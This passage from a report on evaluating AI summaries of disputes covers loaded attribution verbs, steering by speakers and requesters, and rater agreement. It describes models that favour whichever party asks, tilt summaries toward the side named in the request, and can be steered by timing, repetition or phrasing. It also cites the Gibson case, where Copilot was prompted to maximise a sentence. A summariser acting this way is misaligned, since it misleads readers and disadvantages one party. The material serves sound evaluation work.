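Job titles and background information are worth swapping too. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 LLMs that answered yes-or-no questions about how well agents had handled calls. Changing details that should not matter, such as an agent's name, rank or level of politeness, reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the answers, depending on the model. Information about the agent's past performance had the largest effect, reversing up to 16.4%. These models were scoring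 calls rather than summarising them, but a note about Ana's earlier complaints could influence a summariser in a similar way.

### "Said", "claimed" and "explained"

"Ana said she doesn't sleep before those meetings" and "Ana claimed she doesn't sleep before those meetings" both pass the statement check because they attribute the statement to Ana, but "claimed" suggests that she may not be telling the truth. "Explained" has the opposite effect in "Ben explained that he had said the deadline was missed", because people usually use it for things they accept. A summary that uses "claimed" for Ana and "explained" for Ben favors Ben, even if it contains no false statements.

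Medical notes show that people do this too. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) searched 13 million notes that clinicians at one American health system wrote between 2016 and 2023. It looked for words that question a patient's honesty, such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant", and for phrases such as "poor historian", which means the patient gives an unreliable account. Only 0.82% of the notes contained this language. But after adjustment for age, insurance, diagnoses and other factors, the odds of a note containing it were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients. Notes about Black patients were also less likely to call the patient a good historian.

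A list of suspect words isn't enough to find these cases. The word "insists" casts doubt on the patient in "He insists he has stopped drinking" but not in "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist". Beach and colleagues therefore trained a model on excerpts that people had labelled, and it classified 92% of them correctly. Such a model could still misread quarrels, where "insists" can be an accurate description.

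How often language of doubt appears depends on which words are counted. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* included traditional medical terms such as "denies" and "complains", and found language of doubt in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes. Here too, it was more common in notes about Black patients. Clinicians learn these terms in training and may consider them neutral, so an AI scribe that copies normal medical style could repeat the pattern without using any unusual words.

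*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* notes that staff can copy stigmatizing terms from one entry in a patient's record to the next, where more clinicians will see them. Patients may never get the chance to object. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation* describes a patient whose suicide attempt went into her record as "impulsive", although she disagreed.

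Beach and colleagues want developers to program AI note-writing tools to avoid language that undermines patients. This is difficult because attribution can suggest doubt. They point out that "she says she has a headache" commits the writer less than "she has a headache". A medical note can often leave out "she says", but dropping "Ana said" from a summary of a dispute would be what Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion. The fairest solution is therefore to attribute everyone's claims with the same plain verb.

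An evaluator can test for this by listing the verbs that introduce each speaker's statements across many summaries and comparing the lists. Verbs that imply a judgment, such as "claimed", "admitted", "explained" and "insisted", need a separate count. Some will be accurate, but "Ben admitted" would be wrong here because his apology is conditional. For a closer check, the evaluator can replace the verbs with "said" in a copy of the summary, show the two versions to different groups of readers, and ask both groups whom they believe. If the answers differ, the verbs are influencing the readers.

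Beach and colleagues accept that a record should sometimes express doubt, but recommend that clinicians state the problem, for example that the patient is uncertain of some details, instead of calling the patient a poor historian. The same approach works for Ana's complaint. "Ana claimed Ben had called her unreliable" casts doubt on her account without giving a reason. If the summary instead reads "Ana said Ben had called her unreliable, and Ben gave a different account", the personnel officer can see what is in doubt and why.

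## Testing whether a speaker or requester can steer the summary

A summary can favour one side by accident or because someone steered it. A participant can word their remarks so that the summariser is likely to include them, and the requester can tell the model which side to favour. An evaluator can test for either by changing one thing in the conversation or the request and comparing the summaries.

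### Speaking for the record

Evron and Schneier (2025) warn in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that people in meetings will start tailoring what they say to the software that writes the minutes. They call this AI summarization optimization, by analogy with search engine optimization. A participant might repeat a point, make it early or when the topic changes, and use phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the headings in the notes. One of their examples is "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

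Ben's "Good, so we're agreed" fits the description quite well, because it is short and sounds like a line from the minutes. He may not have planned it, since a manager who has sat through years of minuted meetings might talk like this out of habit. An upset employee probably wouldn't, so a summariser that responds to the style could favour managers even if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

Evron and Schneier write that research confirms their concern, but they report no experiment of their own. The evidence is much stronger for timing than for repetition or phrasing.

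When someone speaks in a debate can affect how well a summary represents them. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and BERTScore compared the result with the original speech. For Claude Sonnet 4, their regression implies a score of about 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for one in the middle and 0.22 for the last. The effect was weakest for GPT-5, whose score fell from about 0.50 for the first speaker to 0.40 for the last. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle.

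Speaking order was not random, so those who opened a debate may have made more important speeches. This can't fully explain the effect of position, because Claude and Gemma favoured opposite ends of the same debates. The best time to speak therefore depends on the model, and a participant may not know which model will be used. The effect may be smaller in other types of conversation. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), only 4.0% to 6.1% of interview summaries matched the beginning of the interview clearly better than the middle.

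The evidence on repetition is indirect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, gave four small models a series of five simulated social media feeds, with one statement appearing in every feed. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B rated repeated statements as truer and more important, and Llama 3.1 8B rated them as slightly truer. GPT-5-nano did not rate them as truer. A model that rates a repeated point as more important might well give it more space in a summary, but Bouleimen and colleagues did not test summaries. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* tested summaries and found that how often information occurs in a type of text does not by itself predict whether summaries keep it. This finding does not establish whether Ana gains by saying something three times.

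Evron and Schneier support the claim about phrasing mostly with argument. They cite early research in which models gave too much weight to sentences that sounded like summaries, but they describe no test of whether saying "key takeaway" gets a disputed point into the minutes. They also warn that models cannot reliably distinguish instructions hidden in a transcript from ordinary conversation.

Some of the defences they list could cause harm in a dispute, such as giving repeated content less weight, or discounting stock phrases while "favoring consensus over fervor". People also repeat themselves when they are distressed or feel that nobody has listened, and a lone complainant has no consensus behind her.

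Asking the model to be fair may not work either. When Cunningham and colleagues told their models to give all speakers equal attention, the effect of speaking order did not change significantly. Summarising each speech separately, combining the results by theme and then writing the final summary reduced it. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the implied score for a middle speaker from 0.17 to 0.26 but lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38. The method suits parliamentary speeches, which make sense on their own, but may suit conversations less well, because a reply like Ana's "I suppose" means little without the proposal it answers.

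### *R v Gibson*

A requester can steer a summary more directly, as a police officer did in *R v Jerome Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided on 22 September 2026. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that Gibson had pleaded guilty to offences including causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and was sentenced to 44 months in prison. At sentencing, the prosecution relied on a victim personal statement, in which a victim describes how the crime affected them.

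The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer told Copilot to focus on the knife offence and make the statement meet the higher harm category for sentencing, then quoted the sentencing guideline and said the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep.

This was one of Gibson's grounds of appeal, but it failed. The Court found that the statement drew on the interview, though it read very much like advocacy. The sentencing judge had relied on only a few facts from the statement, including that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The Court was satisfied that the victim had said these things and that the statement had not increased the sentence. It nevertheless called the officer's use of AI "deplorable" and said that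 no officer should prepare a witness statement in this way, and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case.

Checking each claim in a summary against the transcript would not catch steering by omission. Suppose a victim says in an interview that she was terrified, slept badly for a month and now feels mostly like herself again. A summary that includes only the terror and the bad sleep would pass, because the transcript supports both claims. A coverage check would catch the missing recovery only if it were on the list of required content, and someone who wanted the longest prison sentence would leave it off.

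A victim personal statement must also be the victim's own. Dolan and Hill explain that police officers may write statements for witnesses, but that the contents must reflect the witness's "own uninfluenced evidence" and must not argue a case. The transcript can show that the victim said something, but not that she would have chosen to emphasise it. In *Gibson*, the officer's instructions were the clearest evidence of the fault, so an organisation should store the request with every summary.

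### When the request names a side

Requests can tilt a summary without being as blatant as the officer's. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 Swiss court judgments for a judge, for lawyers on each side and for no particular reader. They calculated a favourability score for each summary:

Favourability = share of favourable points kept − share of unfavourable points kept

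If a summary keeps eight of the ten points that help a defendant and five of the ten that hurt, its score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Summaries tended to favour the side they were written for, even when the instructions called for balance. In a preliminary test, another model rated the bias of o1's summaries from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with a neutral expert summary. The average was about 6.5 for summaries written for judges and 7.0 to 7.1 for those written for defence lawyers and lawyers in civil cases.

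A difference of half a point is modest, given that the lawyers' summaries were meant to support the client and rebut the other side. Court judgments are also easier to summarise than quarrels, because the court has already settled the facts. Cho and colleagues are more concerned that models will start to infer the reader's role from earlier conversations. A lawyer who asks for a plain summary could then get a partisan one without realising it.

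Models can also favour whoever is asking. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave 60 two-party disputes to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B, swapping which party was the user and which side came first to make 240 prompts. Both models leaned towards the user. The models were judging the disputes rather than summarising them, but a manager who writes "summarise my meeting with Ana" also reveals which party is asking.

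Removing details that identify the requester is safer than asking the model to ignore them. In a separate test on yes-or-no decisions about people, Christian and Mazor told the models to ignore race and gender. This instruction moved the answers further from those the models gave when the details were absent. A summarising tool could therefore use a fixed request that does not identify the requester.

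### Designing a paired test

A *paired test* for steering works like the gender swaps on care records, but the evaluator changes the names, the talk or the request. Five versions cover the main ways to steer a summary:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Ana and Ben exchange names throughout | Everything else they say, and the order |
| Order | Ben's point comes before Ana's instead of after it | The wording and importance of both points |
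| Repetition | One party makes a point again | The length, by adding a neutral remark to the other version |
| Phrasing | One party introduces a point with "the key takeaway is" | The point itself |
| Request | The request is on behalf of Ana, Ben or neither | The whole transcript |

The evaluator should run the name test both by changing every name in a dialogue and by replacing one name at a time with a new one. *Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues* (2023) compared the two. Changing every name usually affected the summary more, but with one method, about 52% of dialogues had a speaker for whom changing only that name had a larger effect.

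The order test works only with points that make sense in either position. "I suppose" makes no sense before the proposal it answers, so a meeting where each party gives an account in turn suits the test better than Ana and Ben's exchange.

Repetition can legitimately change a summary. If Ana mentions her lost sleep three times, a faithful summary may report that she kept returning to it. A summary is unfaithful if it drops Ben's answer to make room, or presents Ana's accusation as fact because she repeated it.

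The score has to show which party benefits, so the evaluator should compare how fully the summary covers each party rather than measure only the overall fidelity gap. The score must also fall when the summary attributes positions to the wrong speaker. Cunningham and colleagues showed that an ordinary score can largely miss this error, using an invented debate about doughnuts. When they swapped two speakers' positions in the summary, its ordinary BERTScore fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, but the average of the separate scores for each speaker fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

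Whoever scores the summaries should not know which version each came from. The evaluator should also give each party the advantage being tested, such as repetition, in half the pairs. Otherwise, a summariser that always favours the first speaker could appear to favour repetition.

### Fifty pairs

Suppose an evaluator runs the repetition test on 50 conversations, each with two versions. One party repeats a point in one version and makes a neutral remark in the other. The evaluator then checks which version's summary is more favourable to that party. It is the version with the repetition in 34 pairs and the other version in 16.

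A sign test shows how surprising this result would be if repetition had no effect. In that case, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 16, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × Σ C(50, k) ÷ 2⁵⁰, for k from 34 to 50

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 50. The result is about 0.015, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 15 times in 1,000. The test is two-sided because repetition could also count against the speaker. The calculation excludes pairs with equal scores, but the evaluator should report how many there were.

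This is fairly good evidence that repetition steers the summariser, but if the evaluator ran all five tests and would have reported any that succeeded, the usual threshold of 0.05 is too high. A simple correction is to divide it by five, and the p-value of 0.015 is slightly above the resulting threshold of 0.01. The sign test also ignores the size of each difference. The 34 summaries might each have gained a minor detail, or some might have lost Ben's denial altogether, so the evaluator should report the typical difference and read the worst cases.

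The 50 conversations also have to be separate. Running five conversations ten times each produces 50 pairs, but those pairs are not independent. It is better to run each version several times, average the scores and count each conversation once.

### If no difference appears

Suppose instead that 28 of the 50 summaries favour the party who repeated a point. The p-value is about 0.48, so the test has not detected steering. But the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 41% to 70%, and a summariser that favours the repeater 70% of the time would be a serious problem. If the true share were 60%, a test with 50 pairs would detect the steering only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 200 pairs.

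The scoring may also be too crude to detect a tilt. To check, the evaluator can openly ask the model to favour Ana and see whether the score moves in her favour. If a reader can see the tilt but the score doesn't move, a null result from the other tests is very little evidence that the model resists steering.

Even a large test with a sensitive score applies only to the technique, model, instructions and type of conversation it covered. A summariser that is unaffected by repetition may still be affected by timing, and one that produces the same summary for Ana and for Ben may still follow a request for the highest possible sentence. The evaluator should analyse the results for managers and employees separately, in case opposite effects cancel out, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model.

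## Choosing human raters and measuring their agreement

Evaluators test LLM judges, coverage scores and steering tests against human verdicts, so they need to know how far to trust those verdicts. Most studies report how often the raters agreed, but agreement can be high just because errors are rare, and raters can agree on a wrong verdict.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters check the same 100 summary statements:

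| | Rater 2: faithful | Rater 2: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: faithful | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater 1: unfaithful | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 statements, so their raw agreement is 85%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The calculation of pₑ uses each rater's own label rates, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes. Rater 1 chose "faithful" for 88% of the statements and rater 2 for 87%. If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have chosen "faithful" 76.56% of the time (0.88 × 0.87) and "unfaithful" 1.56% of the time (0.12 × 0.13). Chance agreement is therefore 78.12%:

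κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31

Kappa is low because unfaithful statements are rare. Two raters who call almost every statement faithful will agree most of the time, whatever they read. Suppose instead that the raters agreed on 45 faithful and 40 unfaithful statements, and disagreed on the other 15 as before. Raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70.

The correction is useful because raw agreement can be high even when one rater hasn't done the work. If rater 2 had marked all 100 statements "faithful" without opening the transcript, raw agreement with rater 1 would have risen to 88%, but kappa would have been 0.

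With a kappa of 0.31, the two raters' labels are too inconsistent to establish how good the summariser is, though neither rater was necessarily careless. They flagged 20 statements between them but agreed on only 5, so the error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Kappa is also uncertain with so few errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.58.

Published studies show the same effect. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers judged whether software agents had left gaps in checking their own work. They agreed on 28 of 32 cases (87.5%), but kappa was 0.30. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), annotators judged whether research ideas were clear enough to implement. Their raw agreement was slightly higher, at 92%, but kappa was much higher, at 0.84. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 82% in the first study and 50% in the second.

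An evaluator should publish the full table of labels along with kappa. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) also suggests calculating agreement for each type of error and each pair of raters. Raters who agree about which names are wrong may still disagree about whether a summary left out a condition, and a single kappa would not show this difference.

### Krippendorff's alpha

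Cohen's kappa is for two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, missing labels and ordered scales. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the raters' labels were pooled and paired at random. In the example, Dₒ is 0.15. The pool holds 200 labels, 175 "faithful" and 25 "unfaithful", so Dₑ is 2 × 175 × 25 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.22. Alpha is therefore 0.32, almost the same as kappa. On an ordered scale, a gap of three points counts as more disagreement than a gap of one.

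Alpha depends heavily on the question. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) reports that, in a collection of online arguments that five to seven people had labelled, alpha was 0.68 for whether a reply expressed disagreement but only 0.23 for whether it was sarcastic. An evaluator of disputed conversations should expect a similar gap between "Did Ben say this?" and "Was Ana being sarcastic?"

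### Raters who agree and miss the error

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested whether high agreement means that raters have found the errors. It used 96 summaries of amateur short stories from Reddit. Older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote the summaries. Three groups labelled each summary, each group using a different method. The researchers removed false alarms from the third method's results, then merged all three sets and counted 60 summaries as unfaithful.

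| Method | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Kappa with the first method |
|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers label each sentence and explain any error | 35 | – |
| Three of the researchers label whole summaries, then discuss | 43 | 0.36 |
| Three other freelancers label whole summaries after reading possible errors suggested by GPT-4 | 50 | 0.20 |

The first group agreed almost perfectly on individual sentences, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.85. They still missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, although most studies would have treated their labels as the truth. The experts missed 17, including 11 that the first group had caught. Before their discussion, all three experts agreed on only 46% of the summaries.

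Many of the missed errors were small details that seem obvious once pointed out. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her "Karen". In the summary, the same man does both, and only the group with GPT-4's suggestions noticed. An error about who said what would matter much more in a summary of a complaint.

The suggestions also misled people, because that group flagged 15 faithful summaries. This method is therefore good for finding possible errors, but someone has to check them.

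The score also depends on where the raters come from. In a preliminary test, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for freelancers from Upwork and 45% for the researchers. A company could therefore raise its score by choosing Mechanical Turk workers as raters.

Incomplete labels can also make an automatic checker look better than it is. When Subbiah and colleagues used the first group's labels as the standard, the best automatic method had a balanced accuracy of 67%, almost level with the experts' 69%. Against the merged labels, the method scored 65% and the experts 86%. The merged labels favour the experts because they include the experts' own findings, but the first comparison alone would have suggested that the method could replace the experts.

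### One label for a whole summary

Benchmarks often follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence fails the whole summary, but collect only one human label per summary. *Averaging Bias* (August 2026) found that these labels are closer to an average of sentence verdicts.

The researchers had five open models, the largest of them Qwen3-32B, label each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They combined the labels by the strict rule and by averaging. On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. In the larger of these, with 20,000 summaries, the correlations for Qwen3-32B were 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the strict score. On the other two benchmarks, the average did better for only three of the five models.

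Mistakes by the models could have caused this result, because one wrong verdict can change the strict score from 1 to 0 but moves the average only slightly. The researchers therefore had a person label 492 sentences. The best model disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst on up to 29%. According to the paper's proof, these rates are too low to explain the result.

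A more direct check covered summaries that people had passed even though all five models flagged the same sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the benchmark. A reviewer read 78 of these flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful.

Strong evidence shows that people miss or forgive individual errors, but it is less clear that they judge a summary by its average quality. Raters who overlook some errors would produce a similar pattern, because a summary with three errors gives them three chances to notice one. *STORYSUMM* suggests that overlooking is common.

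Researchers rank automatic checkers by how well they match human labels. If raters accept summaries that contain a single error, a checker that passes those summaries can outrank one that flags them. Models trained on the labels may become just as lenient. An evaluator should therefore ask raters for a verdict on every statement, then calculate the summary's label from those verdicts, using the strict rule that one error makes a summary unfaithful.

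### Is disagreement noise or information?

Many evaluators treat disagreement between raters as noise and try to remove it. The annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* studied standard examples and had to pass a quiz on difficult cases before they started. *MDSEval* (2025), a benchmark for summaries of dialogues with images, used three raters per sentence and sent 62 sentences without a majority verdict to an extra round. In *IdeaAMBIG*, a senior annotator settled every disagreement.

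This approach makes sense when a question has one right answer. If one rater thinks Ana apologised and another thinks Ben did, someone has misread line 4. The discussion among the *STORYSUMM* experts was useful for the same reason. It confirmed that 19 summaries the freelancers had judged faithful were unfaithful.

Raters can learn to agree without getting closer to the truth. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. They may have corrected mistakes or moved to a new shared standard, and the higher agreement alone isn't enough to tell which. Evaluators should therefore report the agreement measured before any discussion and keep the original labels.

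Other researchers treat disagreement as information about the text. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked about 50 people to judge each of 500 sentence pairs. The raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. Removing careless raters left an average of 39 judgments per pair.

If the disagreement were only noise, the judgments on each pair should cluster around one point. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single cluster and another that could have several, then tested both on ten judgments they had held back. One cluster was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster, and models with more than one cluster generally predicted the held-back judgments better. The held-back judgments split in the same way as the earlier ones, which random errors would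 not cause.

In one disputed case, people disagreed about how strongly "confess that" implies that the confession is true. Raters could disagree in the same way about the summary "Ben admitted that he had criticised Ana".

Raters disagreed more when they had more context. The average variance of their judgments rose from 0.41 to 0.56 when they saw a whole paragraph instead of a sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to read. It is still a reason to doubt that raters will agree about "I suppose" once they have read the whole transcript.

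*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. A series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements tests AI models on this variation. The first took place in 2021. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second, which covered only subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe the third, which included sarcasm and irony, in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four raters scored the sarcasm of this reply as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale.

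Competitors could predict either the share of raters who chose each label or the label each individual would choose. For unordered labels, one score for the predicted shares is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Of the ten raters who listened to Ana's "I suppose", six heard reluctant assent, three heard agreement and one heard a refusal. A majority vote would record "reluctant assent" and discard the other four raters' labels. An LLM judge that gave "agreement" a share of 100% would be 1.4 away from the actual shares (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1). One that predicted 50% reluctant assent, 40% agreement and 10% refusal would be 0.2 away.

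How to handle disagreement between raters depends on the statement they are judging. Training and discussion suit disagreements about who spoke and what they said. If the words allow several readings, the evaluator should keep the distribution of labels. Storing every individual label is safest in both cases, because the distribution can't be recovered from the majority label alone.

### Telling a slip from a different reading

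An evaluator who wants to keep real differences between raters still has to remove mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to tell the two apart. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason.

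The annotators stood by 89% of their 1,933 reasons, but 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one label that counted as an error. Removing those labels raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the reasons that most of an annotator's colleagues accepted raised it to 0.69 instead, but part of that rise was inevitable because a vote by colleagues removes minority readings as well as errors. Even after the annotators had rejected their own errors, the pairs had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, which means that much of the original disagreement did not come from errors.

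Annotators can also accept a colleague's bad reason. One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. An annotator decided that this contradicted a price of up to $5, then rejected their own reasoning in the second round, but two of the other annotators accepted it.

The method can be adapted to summaries of disputes:

1. Each rater works alone, labels the statement, quotes the words that support the label and gives a reason.
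2. Someone checks the quotation against the recording. A label that depends on words nobody said, or on the wrong speaker, is an error.
3. A few weeks later, the raters judge all the reasons without seeing who wrote them.
4. If a rater rejects their own reason, the evaluator treats the label as a slip. If the rater stands by it and the quotation is accurate, the label counts as a reading.

Raters may disagree about the statement "Ana agreed". One passes it because Ana says "I suppose" straight after Ben's proposal, while another fails it because she has just mentioned losing sleep and sounds reluctant. If both stand by their reasons, they really do interpret the conversation differently. A third rater who passes the statement because "Ana says they're agreed" has made an error, since Ben says that.

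The second step is necessary because people can stand by a mistake. The third takes time, and a quicker version is to repeat some statements later without telling the raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two texts were. Alpha for similarity of meaning was only 0.33, but when raters saw a pair again, their new score was never more than one point from their first. They disagreed with one another much more than with themselves, which suggests that they were applying different standards and made few careless mistakes. The study also included pairs of identical texts to identify raters who weren't paying attention.

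The pattern of disagreement across many statements can help explain its cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement to difficult items, stable differences between raters, and temporary lapses from tiredness or distraction. If everyone struggles with the same few statements, the statements or the instructions are probably unclear. If one rater is consistently stricter than the rest, that person has a different standard. A rater who gives different answers to the same statement has probably had a lapse.

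Chew and colleagues applied this to the *VariErr* data and found all three. Whether a label failed its annotator's later review depended far more on the annotator than on the item. But there were only four annotators, and a stable pattern doesn't prove that both sides are right. Two raters may agree consistently because they share a bad habit or had the same training.

### Outsiders, experts and the speakers themselves

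Outsiders have no stake in the dispute and are easy to recruit, but they are poor at telling what someone felt or intended. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people labelled the emotions in their own social media posts, and six outsiders labelled each post. Kappa between the writers' labels and the outsiders' majority label ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Outsiders of the same age group, gender and race as the writer did slightly better than others. Models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than both groups of outsiders for most emotions but also misread many posts.

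Outsiders also misread sarcasm. In *iSarcasm* (2019), they missed 30% of the tweets meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets they thought were sarcastic were not meant that way. Tweets come with little context, so people who hear a whole conversation may do better.

Outsiders' labels can be more consistent than speakers' own. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, asked people to reply to imagined situations and rate their own sarcasm, then had outsiders rate the same replies. Models trained on the outsiders' labels predicted those labels better than models trained on the speakers' labels predicted the speakers' labels. Consistency is useful for training a model, but the outsiders may share a reading that the speaker never intended. Empathy researchers also have not settled whose ratings to use. *Empathy Detection from Text,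 Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023) counted 13 datasets that used people's ratings of themselves and 30 that used outsiders' ratings.

Ana is the best witness to what she meant by "I suppose", and may notice an omission that nobody else would. Patients, for example, sometimes find errors in their own medical notes. But she and Ben both have a stake in the record. Her memory may also change after the meeting, and what she meant is a separate question from what her words supported. None of these studies had two opposing speakers rate a summary of their own dispute, so the evidence for using them as raters is indirect.

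It is best to give each group the questions it can answer:

| Raters | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | What would an ordinary listener understand from this? | They misread feelings and intentions. |
| Experts in faithfulness, the dialect or the subject | Does the recording support this statement? | They cost more and still miss errors. |
| Ana and Ben | What did you mean? Does the summary give your position? | Each has a stake in the answer. |

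Ana and Ben should separately say what they meant, soon after the meeting and before they see any summary. The evaluator should record Ana's answer as her intention, but shouldn't use it to overrule the outsiders on how her words came across.

Human raters should also work without help from a model if their labels will be used to test one. In the OmniCSEval study, Zhou and colleagues let annotators consult at least three LLMs on difficult cases before deciding for themselves. This may have improved the labels, but it may also have moved them towards the models' answers, which would make the LLM judges look more accurate.

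### How many raters

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five raters per item is usual. This is often too few to show how people divide. If 30% of listeners hear "I suppose" as agreement, the chance that none of three raters will hear it that way is 0.7³, or 34%. The chance falls to 17% with five raters and 3% with ten.

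Comparing two summarisers can take many more raters. Pandita and colleagues used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated two models, one of which matched the human ratings less well, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that could tell them apart. Several measures that use the full distribution of labels needed about 1,000 ratings in total, with 40 to 100 raters per conversation. Measures based on the most common label needed at least 2,500 ratings. For social media comments, however, ten or fewer raters per comment were often enough.

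*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found no single best number of raters per item. With 1,000 items, one measure needed at least 25, while another benefited more from extra items than from extra raters.

An evaluator can save money by using more raters only where the meaning is in doubt. Suppose a test has 50 conversations with 20 statements each, and two statements in each conversation are disputed. Ten raters for every statement would require 10,000 ratings. Ten raters for each disputed statement and two for each of the rest would require 2,800, plus a third rating wherever the two raters disagree.

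The analysis should also account for one person rating many statements. A rater's strictness affects all of their ratings, so 1,000 ratings from ten people contain less information than 1,000 from 1,000 people. In one of the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, the p-value was 0.045 when they accounted for this and 0.019 when they didn't.

### Reporting a split between the parties

If Ana rejects a statement and Ben accepts it, an average of 50% is useless to the personnel officer. The evaluator should report each party's verdict separately, then how the outside listeners split. For "Both agreed the matter was closed", the entry might read "Ana rejected this statement and Ben accepted it. Three of ten outside listeners heard agreement."

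The same applies to a large test. Suppose an employee and a manager each review the summary of their meeting, in 40 different complaints:

| | Manager accepts | Manager rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Employee accepts | 20 | 2 |
| Employee rejects | 16 | 2 |

The parties accepted the summaries in 58 of 80 reviews (72.5%), but employees rejected 18 summaries and managers only 4. Neither the overall acceptance rate nor kappa shows which party rejected more, because both stay the same if the two parties change places. The most informative cases are the 18 in which only one party objected, the employee in 16 and the manager in 2. If each party were equally likely to be the one objecting, then by the sign test a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 800 tests.

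This result doesn't prove that the summariser favours managers, because employees whose complaints went badly might object to any record of the meeting. The evaluator can test that explanation by collecting the same kind of verdicts on minutes written by people, and by asking outsiders to check the rejected statements without knowing who rejected them.

Splitting the outside raters by age, gender or race needs more caution. *Who and What?* (2026) found that differences in labelling may come more from how individuals respond to particular items than from the raters' characteristics. With five raters in each group, one unusually strict rater could create an apparent difference between groups.

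## Auditing clinical and social care notes

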